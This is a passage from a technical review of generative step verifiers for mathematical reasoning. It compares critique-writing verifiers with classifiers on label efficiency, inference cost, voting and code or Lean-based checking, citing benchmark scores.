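Critiques might also save money by making cheap, unreliable labels usable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, flipped some of PRM800K's step labels at random before training. The step classifier became much worse at judging GSM8K solutions, while the generative step verifier declined less. The usual filter, which keeps only critiques that agree with the labels, may explain part of this. Few critiques will call an obviously correct step wrong, so if its label is flipped, the filter tends to discard the example, whereas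 a classifier still trains on it.

Lee and colleagues also compared verifiers trained on single subjects from a 14-subject exam with verifiers trained on all 14. Training on one subject made the classifiers much less accurate in best-of-16 selection, but the generative verifiers lost little accuracy and sometimes improved. This fits the claim that generative verifiers need less data, although training on one subject also reduces the variety of the examples.

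### What the model can do with no labels

TIPS seems to save even more labels. With 3,200 outcome labels, it raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 77.7 on ProcessBench. Fan and colleagues also trained the same model with two older methods that write no critiques, AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM. These scored 28.6 and 26.7 with 3,200 labels, and 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000.

However, the same Qwen model scored 63.8 as a prompted judge, before any verifier training. TIPS beat the better of the two older methods by 32.4 points, but the prompted model already beat that method by 18.5, so TIPS added the other 13.9. The comparison shows that the older methods make poor use of a model that can already check mathematics. It is weaker evidence of how much information TIPS extracts from each label.

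The untrained judge even beat, on average, a classifier trained on step labels. Fan and colleagues trained the classifier from the same model using SCAN, a recent method that cleans up Monte Carlo labels, and it averaged 61.7. It scored much higher than the judge on GSM8K (81.3 against 64.8) but much lower on Omni-MATH (45.0 against 58.1).

The same baseline matters for ThinkPRM, which scored only 9 or 10 points higher than its 14B starting model did with the best prompt. Any graph of accuracy against the number of labels should therefore include the starting model's accuracy with zero labels, when it is simply prompted to write critiques.

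### Removing only the critique

To isolate the critique's effect on accuracy, a test must keep the model and labels the same and change only whether the verifier writes its reasoning. Four projects ran tests close to this, and the table gives their average ProcessBench scores. StepWiser's scores are based on its own method of separating sound from flawed solutions, so they can be compared only with each other.

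| Verifier | How it learned | Verdicts only | With critiques | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 7B | fine-tuning | 60.0 | 75.2 | +15.2 |
| StepWiser, 7B | reinforcement, step labels | 47.9 | 60.5 | +12.6 |
| StepWiser, 1.5B | reinforcement, step labels | 34.3 | 36.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | no verifier training | 47.5 | 63.8 | +16.3 |
| The same model after TIPS | reinforcement, outcome labels | 48.2 | 77.7 | +29.5 |
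| ScalePRM, 14B | fine-tuning | 67.5 | 65.7 | −1.8 |

Zhao and colleagues trained both versions of GenPRM on the same 23,000 examples. The full version also runs short programs, but most of its advantage comes from the written reasoning. The gap between the two versions was similar on easy and hard problems, ranging from 13.9 to 17.7 points across the subsets.

The verdict-only version may be a weak baseline, though, because its starting model had learned to reason at length before answering, and the verdict-only training made it answer at once. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a classifier of the same size trained on about 344,000 examples, reached 73.5, only 1.7 points below GenPRM. GenPRM-32B scored slightly below Qwen's 72B classifier. So with a single critique per step, writing critiques mostly helped GenPRM roughly match a well-trained classifier with about a fifteenth as much data.

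Xiong and colleagues separated the effect of critiques from that of reinforcement learning. In the 7B model, each added about 12 points to an ordinary classifier's score of 35.7. In the 1.5B model, reinforcement learning raised the score from 24.1 to 34.3, but critiques added only 1.9 points. On MATH and Omni-MATH, the smaller model did about equally well with and without critiques. This is plausibly because a critique helps only if the model can carry out the check it describes, which the 1.5B model often can't.

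The cleanest comparison for TIPS comes before training, when Fan and colleagues gave the same model two prompts. The model scored 63.8 when told to reason first and 47.5 when told to output only labels. Training then added 13.9 points with critiques and 0.7 without. The smaller gain doesn't show that a verifier can't learn without critiques, because GRPO learns from differences between outputs for the same solution, and without critiques the outputs hardly differed. Their entropy was 0.002, compared with 0.31 with critiques. StepWiser's verdict-only model did improve under reinforcement learning, where Xiong and colleagues gave it step labels and took measures to keep its verdicts varied.

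Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of verifier from the same base models: classifiers and generative verifiers, each judging either steps or whole solutions. On mathematics, the generative verifiers were better than the classifiers at choosing among 16 solutions when 16 critiques were averaged for each solution, which agrees with most of the results in the table. With only a few critiques per solution, the generative step verifier sometimes did worse than the classifiers at judging OlympiadBench solutions.

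The generative verifier that judged whole solutions was also slightly better at selection than the one that judged steps, although it was trained on outcome labels and the other on human step labels. The written reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the step verdicts when choosing among finished solutions. Locating an error or guiding a search still requires a verifier that judges steps.

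### When the verdict-only version wins

ScalePRM found the opposite. Its verdict-only model scored 67.5, and its model that writes critiques scored 65.7, although the critique model did better on MATH, 70.3 against 67.9. Chance could explain a single gap of 1.8 points but probably not the whole pattern, because the verdict-only model led under all six ways of making the training labels, by 1.6 to 4.1 points.

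The starting model may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. Rahman and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length by default. They list this as a limitation and suggest that critiques might do better with a reasoning model. But StepWiser's 7B model is an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family, and critiques raised its score by 12.6 points.

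Another difference is that StepWiser learned by reinforcement from its own critiques, while ScalePRM learned by imitating a larger model's. When Xiong and colleagues trained StepWiser's 1.5B model on a fixed set of critiques, it also did no better than a classifier. Imitation may teach a model to write text that looks like checking before it can check reliably. A model that gives only verdicts has less to imitate, and all its training goes into those verdicts.

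This suggests that critiques help most when the starting model already reasons well or when reinforcement learning improves its checking. R-PRM (She et al.) is a partial exception. It was trained by imitation from an ordinary starting model, yet it scored 65.2, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen classifier trained on PRM800K. That comparison wasn't controlled. The most direct way to settle the question would be to run ScalePRM's comparison on a reasoning model, which nobody has done.

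The quality of the critiques may matter too. The verdict-only model led by 4.1 points when the labels came from a single critique, and by 1.8 after voting on each step. Voting improved the labels for both models, but it also ensured that the chosen critique agreed with the majority on every step, which probably removed some of the worst reasoning. The critique-writing model did better when Rahman and colleagues used the two verifiers to train a solver, so the ProcessBench result doesn't show which is more useful for that purpose.

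### What the label counts leave out

The label counts in these papers cover only part of the supervision behind each verifier.

| Project | Labels or examples reported | Who wrote the training critiques | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPRM | 8,000 human step labels | QwQ-32B-Preview | trained on R1's reasoning |
| GenPRM | 23,000 examples, Monte Carlo labels | QwQ-32B | trained on R1's reasoning |
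| StepWiser | Monte Carlo labels for 40,000 problems | the verifier itself | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
| TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | the verifier itself | Qwen3-4B |
| ScalePRM | no human labels or reference answers | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |

The starting model is probably the largest omission. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the models behind ThinkPRM and GenPRM on reasoning from R1, a much larger model that learned largely from problems with checkable answers. The classifier in the ThinkPRM comparison started from the same model, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But the comparison shows only that, when a model can already reason, having it write a critique uses that ability better than training it to output a score. It doesn't show that 8,000 labels can teach a model to verify from scratch. The results of TIPS also depended heavily on the starting model.

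A larger "teacher" model also wrote the critiques for ThinkPRM, GenPRM and ScalePRM. In the ThinkPRM comparison, only the generative verifier benefited from the teacher. The classifier could have benefited too if the teacher had labelled extra solutions for it. The GenPRM and ScalePRM comparisons in the table of scores are fairer, because both versions used labels that the teacher had produced or confirmed. The version with critiques scored 15.2 points higher than the classifier in GenPRM and 1.8 points lower in ScalePRM. The teacher's help therefore can't explain all of the advantage in GenPRM, but how much of ThinkPRM's lead it explains is unknown.

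The filter also uses labels, including those on solutions whose critiques it discards. For ThinkPRM, this probably adds few labels. The full run by Khalifa and colleagues sampled four critiques for each of 98,000 solutions and kept 65,000 critiques, or about one in six. At that rate, keeping 1,000 would require sampling about 6,000 critiques of 1,500 solutions, which would have roughly 11,000 step labels in total. That is more than 8,000 but still under 2% of the full set.

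GenPRM's count of 23,000 examples leaves out much more of the labelling work. Zhao and colleagues labelled about 47,000 examples and kept those 23,000. Assuming five steps per solution and 64 completions per step, the labels took about 15 million completions, not counting the solutions sampled at the start. ScalePRM needs no reference answers, but its teacher model wrote about a million critiques.

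A fair account would list every human label the project used, the reference answers, the completions used for Monte Carlo labels, and the text the teacher wrote. It would also describe how the starting model learned to reason, even if nobody can measure precisely what that took. Then it would compare verifiers built with the same total budget. A classifier would get the same teacher and budget, which could be spent on labels for many more solutions, since a label is much shorter than a critique. The untrained model, prompted as a judge, would be the baseline.

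None of these projects has done this. The nearest attempt is a column in Fan and colleagues' results that lists the kind of supervision used to train each verifier. It lists human labels plus help from a stronger model for ThinkPRM, and Monte Carlo labels plus the same kind of help for GenPRM. The column doesn't give amounts. It also leaves out the training of the starting model, which favours TIPS because that method depends most on what its starting model can already do.

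For someone who can download a reasoning model and a capable teacher, most of the omitted work has already been done, and the method does save human labels. Training ThinkPRM took only a small fraction of PRM800K and a few hours on one chip. The saving is less certain in fields where available models reason poorly, because the teacher's critiques would fail the filter more often and the starting model would be weaker.

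## What does the critique cost, and does more verification compute pay?

A developer trains a verifier once, but the user uses compute on a critique every time the verifier checks a solution. Suppose a solver writes 32 solutions to a problem, each 700 tokens long, about the average that Xiong and colleagues measured for their Qwen solvers. The solutions total 22,400 tokens. Most of ThinkPRM's critiques are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, so critiquing each solution once adds between 32,000 and 160,000 tokens, and critiquing each one four times adds between 128,000 and 640,000. With the compute needed for one critique per solution, the user could sample between 46 and 229 more solutions from a solver the same size as the verifier.

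A step classifier reads each solution once and writes nothing. Reading is much faster than writing because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text together but has to produce new tokens one after another. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, timed a classifier and a generative verifier on a single H100 chip. Their 32-billion-parameter solver took about 24 minutes to write 32 solutions to a problem from the 2025 AIME competition. The classifier scored all 32 in 1.7 seconds. Heimdall, a generative verifier that judges whole solutions, took 57 minutes to critique each of them twice. Critiquing each solution once with Heimdall took about one and a half times as many arithmetic operations as writing the solutions, while scoring them with the classifier took 2% as many.

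Writing critiques accounts for only part of the difference between these figures, because Heimdall has 32 billion parameters and the classifier only 1.5 billion. The classifier also read only the final write-up of each solution, without the long reasoning before it. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a small verifier can write critiques with less computation. A 3,000-token critique of a 700-token solution from a 14B solver takes a little under half as much computation as the solution if the 1.5B version of ThinkPRM writes it, and more than four times as much if the 14B version does.

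### Several critiques of the same solution

Parallel scaling multiplies this compute by the number of critiques. The table shows how much eight critiques add to the average ProcessBench score. StepWiser's scores are based on its own split of the solutions, so only its gain can be compared with GenPRM's.

| Verifier | One critique | Eight critiques | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 | +6.1 |
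| GenPRM, 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 | +5.3 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 | +5.0 |
| StepWiser, 7B | 61.9 | 64.1 | +2.2 |

Zhao and colleagues found that extra critiques helped more on harder problems. For the 7B GenPRM, eight critiques added 2.3 points on GSM8K and 7.0 on Omni-MATH. The 1.5B model gained 8.0 points on Omni-MATH but lost 1.5 on GSM8K.

With eight critiques, the 7B model scores 2.9 points higher than the 32B model with one. If the critiques are equally long, this takes about 1.75 times as much computation (8 × 7 against 32). Among the smaller models, extra critiques don't make up for using a weaker model. The 1.5B model with eight critiques uses more computation than the 7B model with one and scores almost 12 points lower.

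The gains from averaging more ThinkPRM critiques level off quickly. When Khalifa and colleagues used the 14B version to choose among solutions to 100 MATH problems, averaging four critiques improved accuracy, but eight did about as well as four. In guided search on the same problems, using four critiques from the 1.5B version instead of one raised accuracy by more than 5 points.

Voting on verdicts has the same weakness as voting on training labels: it can't correct a mistake that most critiques share. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, makes the same point about voting over solutions. To see how much this matters, suppose that a single critique gives the right verdict on 70% of steps on average in each of two cases. In the first, errors are independent, and the critique has a 70% chance of being right on every step. In the second, critiques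 share errors, and each has a 90% chance of being right on the three quarters of steps that are easy but only a 10% chance on the quarter that contain a trap.

| Critiques in the vote | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 75.0% |

As critiques are added, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% if their errors are independent, but it levels off at 75% if the errors are shared. In the shared case, five critiques achieve nearly all of the possible gain. If the false step in the zero-power problem leads critiques into the same error, adding more of them only makes the wrong verdict more certain.

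Xiong and colleagues suggest that StepWiser's gain is also modest because a verdict has only two possible values. When solvers vote on an answer, their mistakes are usually spread over several wrong answers, so the right answer can win without a majority. For example, if 40% of solutions reach the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong ones, the right answer usually wins. But if 60% of the verdicts on a step are wrong, they are all the same, so the right verdict loses.

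This can't be the whole explanation, since GenPRM's verdicts also have two values and it gained more than twice as much as StepWiser. Reinforcement learning may account for some of the difference. It made StepWiser's verdicts too uniform early on, and StepWiser's critiques may still vary less than GenPRM's despite the remedy.

### Asking the verifier to check again

Sequential scaling prompts ThinkPRM to continue by adding a phrase after each finished critique. The phrase is "Let me double check" for the second round, "Let's verify again" for the third and "Did I miss something?" for the fourth. The phrases differ because repeating one made the model repeat its previous check. Each round can use up to 8,192 tokens, so four rounds can use about 32,000.

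Khalifa and colleagues tried this on 200 solutions from the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, using the same phrases for ThinkPRM and for a prompted judge built on the same model. The judge's score fell once it used more than 16,000 tokens, while ThinkPRM made better use of the extra length. At the same token budget, ThinkPRM scored 7.2 points higher than the judge. It also beat the 14B classifier by 15 points. Part of the 7.2-point gap could be chance, since the test used only 200 solutions. The researchers also made little effort to find the best phrases.

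The judge may have declined because a question such as "Did I miss something?" suggests that something is wrong, and a model that hasn't learned to stop after checking may then reverse a correct verdict.

Khalifa and colleagues also compared the two kinds of scaling directly, having ThinkPRM write either two or four separate critiques, or one critique with the same number of rounds. The results were nearly equal, though separate critiques did slightly better when ThinkPRM chose among eight solutions. Separate critiques can also be generated at the same time, whereas each new round has to wait for the previous one and starts from text that may already contain a mistake.

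### More solutions or more critiques?

All of these comparisons hold the solutions fixed and ask whether more checking helps. A user with a limited budget could also spend it on more solutions and take the most common answer, which needs no verifier. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. They measured cost as

$$C(S,V) = S\,(1 + \lambda V),$$

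where $S$ is the number of solutions, $V$ is the number of critiques of each solution and $\lambda$ is the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. One unit is the cost of one solution. The formula assumes that the solver and the verifier are the same size.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B generated solutions to 128 MATH problems, and a copy fine-tuned on GPT-4o's critiques judged whole solutions. The critiques could be up to twice as long as the solutions, so $\lambda$ was 2. The researchers sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and up to 32 critiques per solution. The verifier's answer came from the solution with the highest average score.

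When Singhi and colleagues included critiques in the budget, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy. With 32 critiques per solution, it matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but each solution took 65 units of computation instead of one. To beat the best result from voting by 3.8%, or at most five of the 128 problems, the verifier needed 128 times as much computation. The pattern held for other models and tests.

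| Solver and verifier | Test | Compute to match voting | Compute for a further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× for 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× for 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× to almost double the score |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 64× for 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× for 2.5% |

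Verification eventually outperforms voting because voting stops improving, which happened at about 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. Once the most common answer is wrong, sampling more solutions usually doesn't change it, and only a verifier can pick out a right answer that the solver rarely reaches. This also explains why verification helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, using the fine-tuned verifier solved up to 30% more problems than voting did.

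A user with a large enough compute budget for critiques still has to divide it between sampling solutions and critiquing them. Singhi and colleagues found that, for a compute budget $C$, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of critiques per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and generate about 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

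These numbers depend considerably on the quality of the verifier. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than the same model used as a prompted judge to reach the same accuracy. Better verifiers could therefore overtake voting with much less computation than the table implies. The selection rule may also have put the verifier at a disadvantage, because it picked the highest-scoring solution without considering how many others reached the same answer. Counting those matches would have required no extra model computation.

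### Combining votes with cheap scores

Montgomery and colleagues compared selection rules using their 1.5B classifier and 32 solutions per problem. On AIME 2025, choosing the most common answer was right 66.6% of the time, choosing the answer from the highest-scoring solution was right 60.8% of the time, and a weighted vote like ThinkPRM's was right 68.8% of the time. With many candidates, at least one wrong solution may well get a very high score by accident, and the weighted vote protects against this.

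Another rule did about as well, at 69.1%. It scores each answer $a$ as

$$\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average score of the solutions that reach the answer, $n_a$ is the number of those solutions, $N$ is the total number of solutions, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The second term penalises answers with little support. Among 32 solutions, an answer with an average score of 0.70 from 15 solutions ends up at 0.59, while an answer that a single solution reached with a score of 0.95 ends up at 0.08.

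Heimdall's scores went through the same rule, so the comparison between the two verifiers was fairer than one between voting and best-of-N. At Heimdall's most efficient setting, two critiques per solution, the classifier gave better results up to a budget of $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, enough to sample about 35 solutions without checking any. Heimdall did better above that budget. With one critique per solution, it never did better than the classifier, even with 128 solutions.

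The paper's most striking figure is a 15.3% advantage for the classifier at a time limit of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's own timings, this is just enough for the solver to write one solution and for Heimdall to critique it twice. Heimdall therefore had only one solution to choose from, while the classifier had about 16. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall had time for four solutions, the advantage fell to 2.8%.

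A classifier takes so little compute that it can seem worth using even when it barely helps. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) compares plain and weighted voting on five tests, with a verifier that added less than 2% to the token count. With 25 solutions, weighting raised accuracy on OlympiadBench from 38.5% to 40.0% but lowered it on the question-answering test CsQA from 47.8% to 43.6%. Averaged over all five tests, plain voting scored 55.5% and weighted voting 55.0%.

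Singhi et al. and Montgomery et al. both tested verifiers that judge whole solutions. Their results probably also apply to step verifiers that choose among finished solutions, since this doesn't require locating the error. They are less informative about guided search, where a step verifier can save tokens by abandoning a solution as soon as it goes wrong. When StepWiser guided a 7B solver through MATH problems, the solver wrote an average of 653 tokens that the verifier accepted and 295 that it rejected. These counts leave out the critiques StepWiser wrote for every chunk, which would have to be included to compare this search with voting at equal compute.

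*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares a proof-step verifier with a vote that uses about as many tokens. The verifier checks the steps of a proof and either certifies an answer or declines to give one. It wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, and the solver wrote 5,284 per solution, so the vote used eight solutions and gave an answer only if all eight agreed. The verifier certified 105 answers in three runs, and 92 were correct (87.6%), compared with 29 of the vote's 35 answers (82.9%). Over 35 answers, that difference amounts to fewer than two correct answers.

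The result also depends on how the budget counts the tokens the verifier reads. It read 71,628 tokens per problem, in addition to the tokens it wrote. If a token read counts as much as a token written, the equivalent budget is enough for 19 solutions instead of eight. Real prices fall between ignoring the tokens read and counting them in full, because reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one but much less time.

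A third use of the budget is to let the solver reason for longer before it answers. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compares this with several ways of improving a finished answer. The best of these verified only selected answers, using a controller based on the chance of fixing a wrong answer and the risk of spoiling a right one. On mathematics, however, a longer first attempt used computation more efficiently.

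### Spending more on the hard steps

Many steps in a solution need little checking. A 300-token critique confirming that 32 divided by 4 is 8 adds almost nothing, so several groups have tried to reserve long critiques for the steps that need them.

In *Dyve*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14B verifier to choose how much to write when checking each step. Dyve writes a single "+" if the step is clearly correct, and otherwise an analysis of up to 8,192 tokens. A reasoning model created the training examples by marking the steps it was sure of with a "+" in each solution and analysing the rest at length.

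Dyve took less time per solution than the model it started from did when prompted as a judge, and only slightly more than a version that always answered with one token. Adding the long analyses to the training raised its ProcessBench score from 56.0 to 58.3 on MATH and from 37.7 to 47.2 on Omni-MATH, so they helped mainly on hard problems. Dyve's average of 55.8 is far below the 75.2 of the smaller GenPRM-7B, which critiques every step, but the two differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from the short checks. The design does carry a risk, because Dyve gives a "+" to a false step that looks obviously right and never returns to it.

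*Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same group's next verifier, FlexiVe, which makes this decision for a whole solution. FlexiVe first writes $k$ short checks, each of which names the first wrong step or reports no error. If enough of them agree, FlexiVe accepts their answer. Otherwise it writes $k/8$ long critiques, or one if $k$ is below 8, and uses them to decide. In the group's tests on GSM8K and MATH, short checks used 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than long ones.

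FlexiVe averaged 79.7 on ProcessBench with 32 short checks and 80.8 with 128. Always writing 64 long critiques scored 86.3. If a short check takes a thirtieth of the computation of a long critique, 128 short checks take about as much as four long critiques. When the short checks disagree, FlexiVe also writes 16 long critiques, which brings the total to about 20. On that assumption, FlexiVe with 128 short checks scored 5.5 points lower than always writing 64 long critiques, but used less than a third of the computation.

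Choosing which states to check can improve accuracy with fewer checks. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) describes a search in which checking every intermediate state took 64 verifier calls and solved 45.0% of the problems. Filtering the states first and allocating calls by state type took 54 calls and solved 51.8%. Calls can differ in length when the verifier writes critiques, so fewer calls may not mean less compute.

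FlexiVe's rule treats disagreement among short checks as a sign of difficulty, so it can fail when the checks make the same mistake. In the earlier calculation, nine out of ten critiques gave the wrong verdict on a step with a trap. If eight short checks were wrong that often, at least seven would agree on the wrong verdict 81% of the time, and a rule that required seven to agree would accept it without running the long critiques. FlexiVe has some protection because its checks identify a specific step. Checks that wrongly blame a step may pick different ones, and the disagreement then triggers the long critiques. Checks that miss an error all report that the solution has none, so they don't disagree with each other.

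## What do code execution and formal checkers add?

Running a calculation outside the model, in a Python interpreter, might catch a mistake that most of the critiques share, because the result doesn't depend on what the critiques assumed. Sampling more critiques doesn't help in that case. Some verifiers call a tool whenever they check a solution, which adds time to every check. Other projects use the tool only to prepare training labels, and the finished verifier works without it.

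### Running code inside a critique

GenPRM, the verifier built by Zhao and colleagues, first analyzes each step in words, then writes a short Python program to test whatever in the step can be computed. The software runs the program and inserts the output into the text. The verifier comments on the output, sometimes writes a second program, and finally answers Yes or No. The output is only additional text for the verifier, so it doesn't determine the verdict.

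In one example, the first step of a solution for simplifying $\cos 54^\circ \cos 4^\circ - \cos 36^\circ \cos 86^\circ$ replaces $\cos 86^\circ$ with $\sin 2^\circ$. Since $\cos(90^\circ - x) = \sin x$, the replacement should be $\sin 4^\circ$. GenPRM first approved the step, writing that 86 is 90 minus 2. Its program then compared the two values symbolically and printed "False". The verifier wrote that they were still equal numerically and ran a second program, which also printed "False". Symbolic software can fail to recognise a true identity, so a second test was reasonable. Given 0.0698 for $\cos 86^\circ$ and 0.0349 for $\sin 2^\circ$, the verifier still repeated the false identity once more before it worked out that 90 − 86 is 4 and rejected the step. The code exposed the error, but the verdict changed only when the verifier accepted the result.

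Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM-7B with and without each component to measure how much the code contributes. The table gives average ProcessBench scores with eight votes.

| Training data | What the verifier writes when tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | code, not run | 64.2 |
| Code only | code, run | 69.6 |
| Critiques only | critique | 78.8 |
| Both | critique | 79.3 |
| Both | critique and code, not run | 79.9 |
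| Both | critique and code, run | 80.5 |

Running the code adds 5.4 points when the verifier writes code but no critique. When it also writes a critique, the whole code component adds 1.7 points, and only 0.6 of that comes from running the programs. The rest comes from training on code and writing it, which may help because the verifier has to restate the step precisely. Gains this small could be due to chance. They also vary by benchmark. The full version scored 4.6 points higher than the critique-only version on GSM8K but 2.1 points lower on OlympiadBench.

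One likely reason is that the written critique already redoes most of the arithmetic. In another of the paper's examples, a solution about an ellipse computes $9 - \tfrac{9}{4}$ as $\tfrac{27}{4} - \tfrac{9}{4}$, subtracting the same quantity twice. GenPRM caught this error without code. Voting over eight critiques also removes many occasional errors. Execution might therefore add more to a single critique, but this test didn't measure that.

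### Calculations the model can't do itself

Code should be more useful when a step depends on something a model can't work out in words, such as comparing a protein sequence with a database. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses solutions of this kind in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. The solvers search the web and run scientific software as they reason, and the verifier judges each step, including whether the solver chose a suitable tool and interpreted the result correctly.

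Sci-PRM uses tools to label its training data, but the verifier itself runs none. A single call to scientific software often takes one to five minutes, which is too long for a verifier that has to score many solutions. During labelling, a step gets a negative label if its code crashes or its search finds nothing. The remaining steps get Monte Carlo labels, and a language model also checks how the solver used the tool.

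The team tested what execution adds to an untrained judge, using steps with tool calls from molecular biology and chemistry problems. The judge was right 51% of the time without running anything and 86% of the time when it could run the code. With execution, it took an average of 283 seconds per query, nearly all of it spent waiting for outside services. Sci-PRM was right 76% of the time and took less than a second.

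The gain of 35 percentage points is far larger than any in GenPRM's results, but the test favours judges that run code. The labelling procedure marked a step wrong if its code failed to run, so a judge that runs the same code can recover some labels directly. The comparison is less informative about code that runs but gives a misleading result.

Steps about images raise a similar problem, because a verifier that reads the solver's description of a diagram may accept it without looking carefully. *TIM-PRM* (2025) describes a verifier that plans which facts it needs, then asks a separate tool its own questions about the image. If a step claims that an angle is a right angle, the verifier can ask for the angle's size without mentioning the claim, which is then less likely to influence the answer.

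Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, give the tool more control over which steps are kept. Their solver has to write each step in a fixed format that gives an operation from a list of more than 120, the quantities it applies to, and the result with its units. A checker repeats the calculation, and the software discards the step if the numbers or units don't match. A step classifier then scores the remaining steps.

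The checker can't detect when the solver uses the wrong quantity. If a formula needs the initial velocity and the solver puts in the final velocity, the result is still a plausible number in the right units. The team therefore created wrong steps that pass the checker, by swapping in a different formula or another quantity with the same units, and trained the classifier on them.

The system averaged 74.2 on ProcessBench with the checker and 68.8 without it. The 5.4-point difference probably overstates what a checker would add to an ordinary verifier, because the classifier's training had left arithmetic to the checker. Removing the checker therefore removed the part of the system meant to catch arithmetic errors. Unlike GenPRM's programs, the checker also saved computation. In guided search, it cut the number of steps that the classifier had to score by 28%.

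### How Lean labels a proof written in words

Formal checkers are more exact than test programs, but they accept only formal languages. In 2025, Kamoi and colleagues introduced FoVer, which trains step verifiers on problems already stated formally. Z3, a program that decides whether logical statements can all be true at once, labels the steps of logic problems, and the proof checker Isabelle labels the steps of mathematical proofs. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) reports that the resulting verifiers also improved on ordinary mathematics and on reasoning in everyday language, which neither tool can check directly.

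Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, obtain formal labels for proofs written in ordinary language. They use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. A model receives a theorem and writes its proof as numbered sentences, each paired with a line of Lean that is supposed to do the same thing. To prove that $2t \le 1 + t^2$, for example, one proof has four sentences:

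1. The square $(t-1)^2$ is never negative.
2. It equals $t^2 - 2t + 1$.
3. So $t^2 - 2t + 1 \ge 0$.
4. Rearranging gives the result.

Lean accepted all four matching lines, so all four sentences got the label "correct". When Lean rejects a line, the matching sentence and every later one get the label "incorrect".

The model writes the whole proof without seeing Lean's feedback, because otherwise it would fix its mistakes and leave few errors to label. It is not told to make mistakes. The pipeline used Claude models on about 17,800 theorems, many chosen for their difficulty, and plenty of the attempts failed. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 step labels, produced without human annotation.

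A formal checker can reject a line even when the mathematics is correct. One proof shows that if $d$ divides $n$, then $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$. Its third step uses the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$. Lean rejected the line because it cited a library theorem in a form that the installed version didn't accept. To catch such cases, a second model reads Lean's error message, tries once to repair purely formal mistakes, and sorts the remaining failures by type.

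Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of the labelled proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Most of the disagreement came from failures that the second model had attributed to the formal code, such as a misapplied library theorem, and the team removed all of these. But in the two largest remaining classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, Claude still considered 26 of 60 rejected steps sound, though it may have been too generous with some of them. Lean's acceptance of a line is therefore strong evidence that the step is right, but its rejection is much weaker evidence of an error.

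### Training on the Lean labels

The finished verifier never sees Lean. It reads the sentences, reasons in writing, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, and the reward

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\cdot\mathbb{1}(\hat v = v),$$

where $\hat v$ is the verifier's verdict and $v$ is the true one. If the proof contains an error, $R_{\text{step}}$ is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the proof is sound, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 when every label is "correct" and 0 otherwise.

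In the paper's worked example, step 5 of a six-step proof asserts without justification that one element of a group is unchanged when conjugated by another, which makes steps 5 and 6 incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 labels all four correct steps accurately but only half of the incorrect ones, so $R_{\text{step}}$ is $1 \times 0.5$. Its verdict on the whole proof is right, so the reward is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$. Labelling all six steps incorrect would earn only the 0.3 for the verdict, and labelling them all correct would earn nothing.

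The reward is also zero if the verdict contradicts the step labels, for example if the verifier marks step 6 wrong and then calls the proof correct. The verifier must write some reasoning to earn the reward, but nothing checks whether that reasoning is true or supports the labels.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on this data and, for comparison, on PRM800K's human labels, with the same method and the same number of updates.

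| Test | Untrained | PRM800K labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (200 held-out proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify (open-ended proofs) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (first error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

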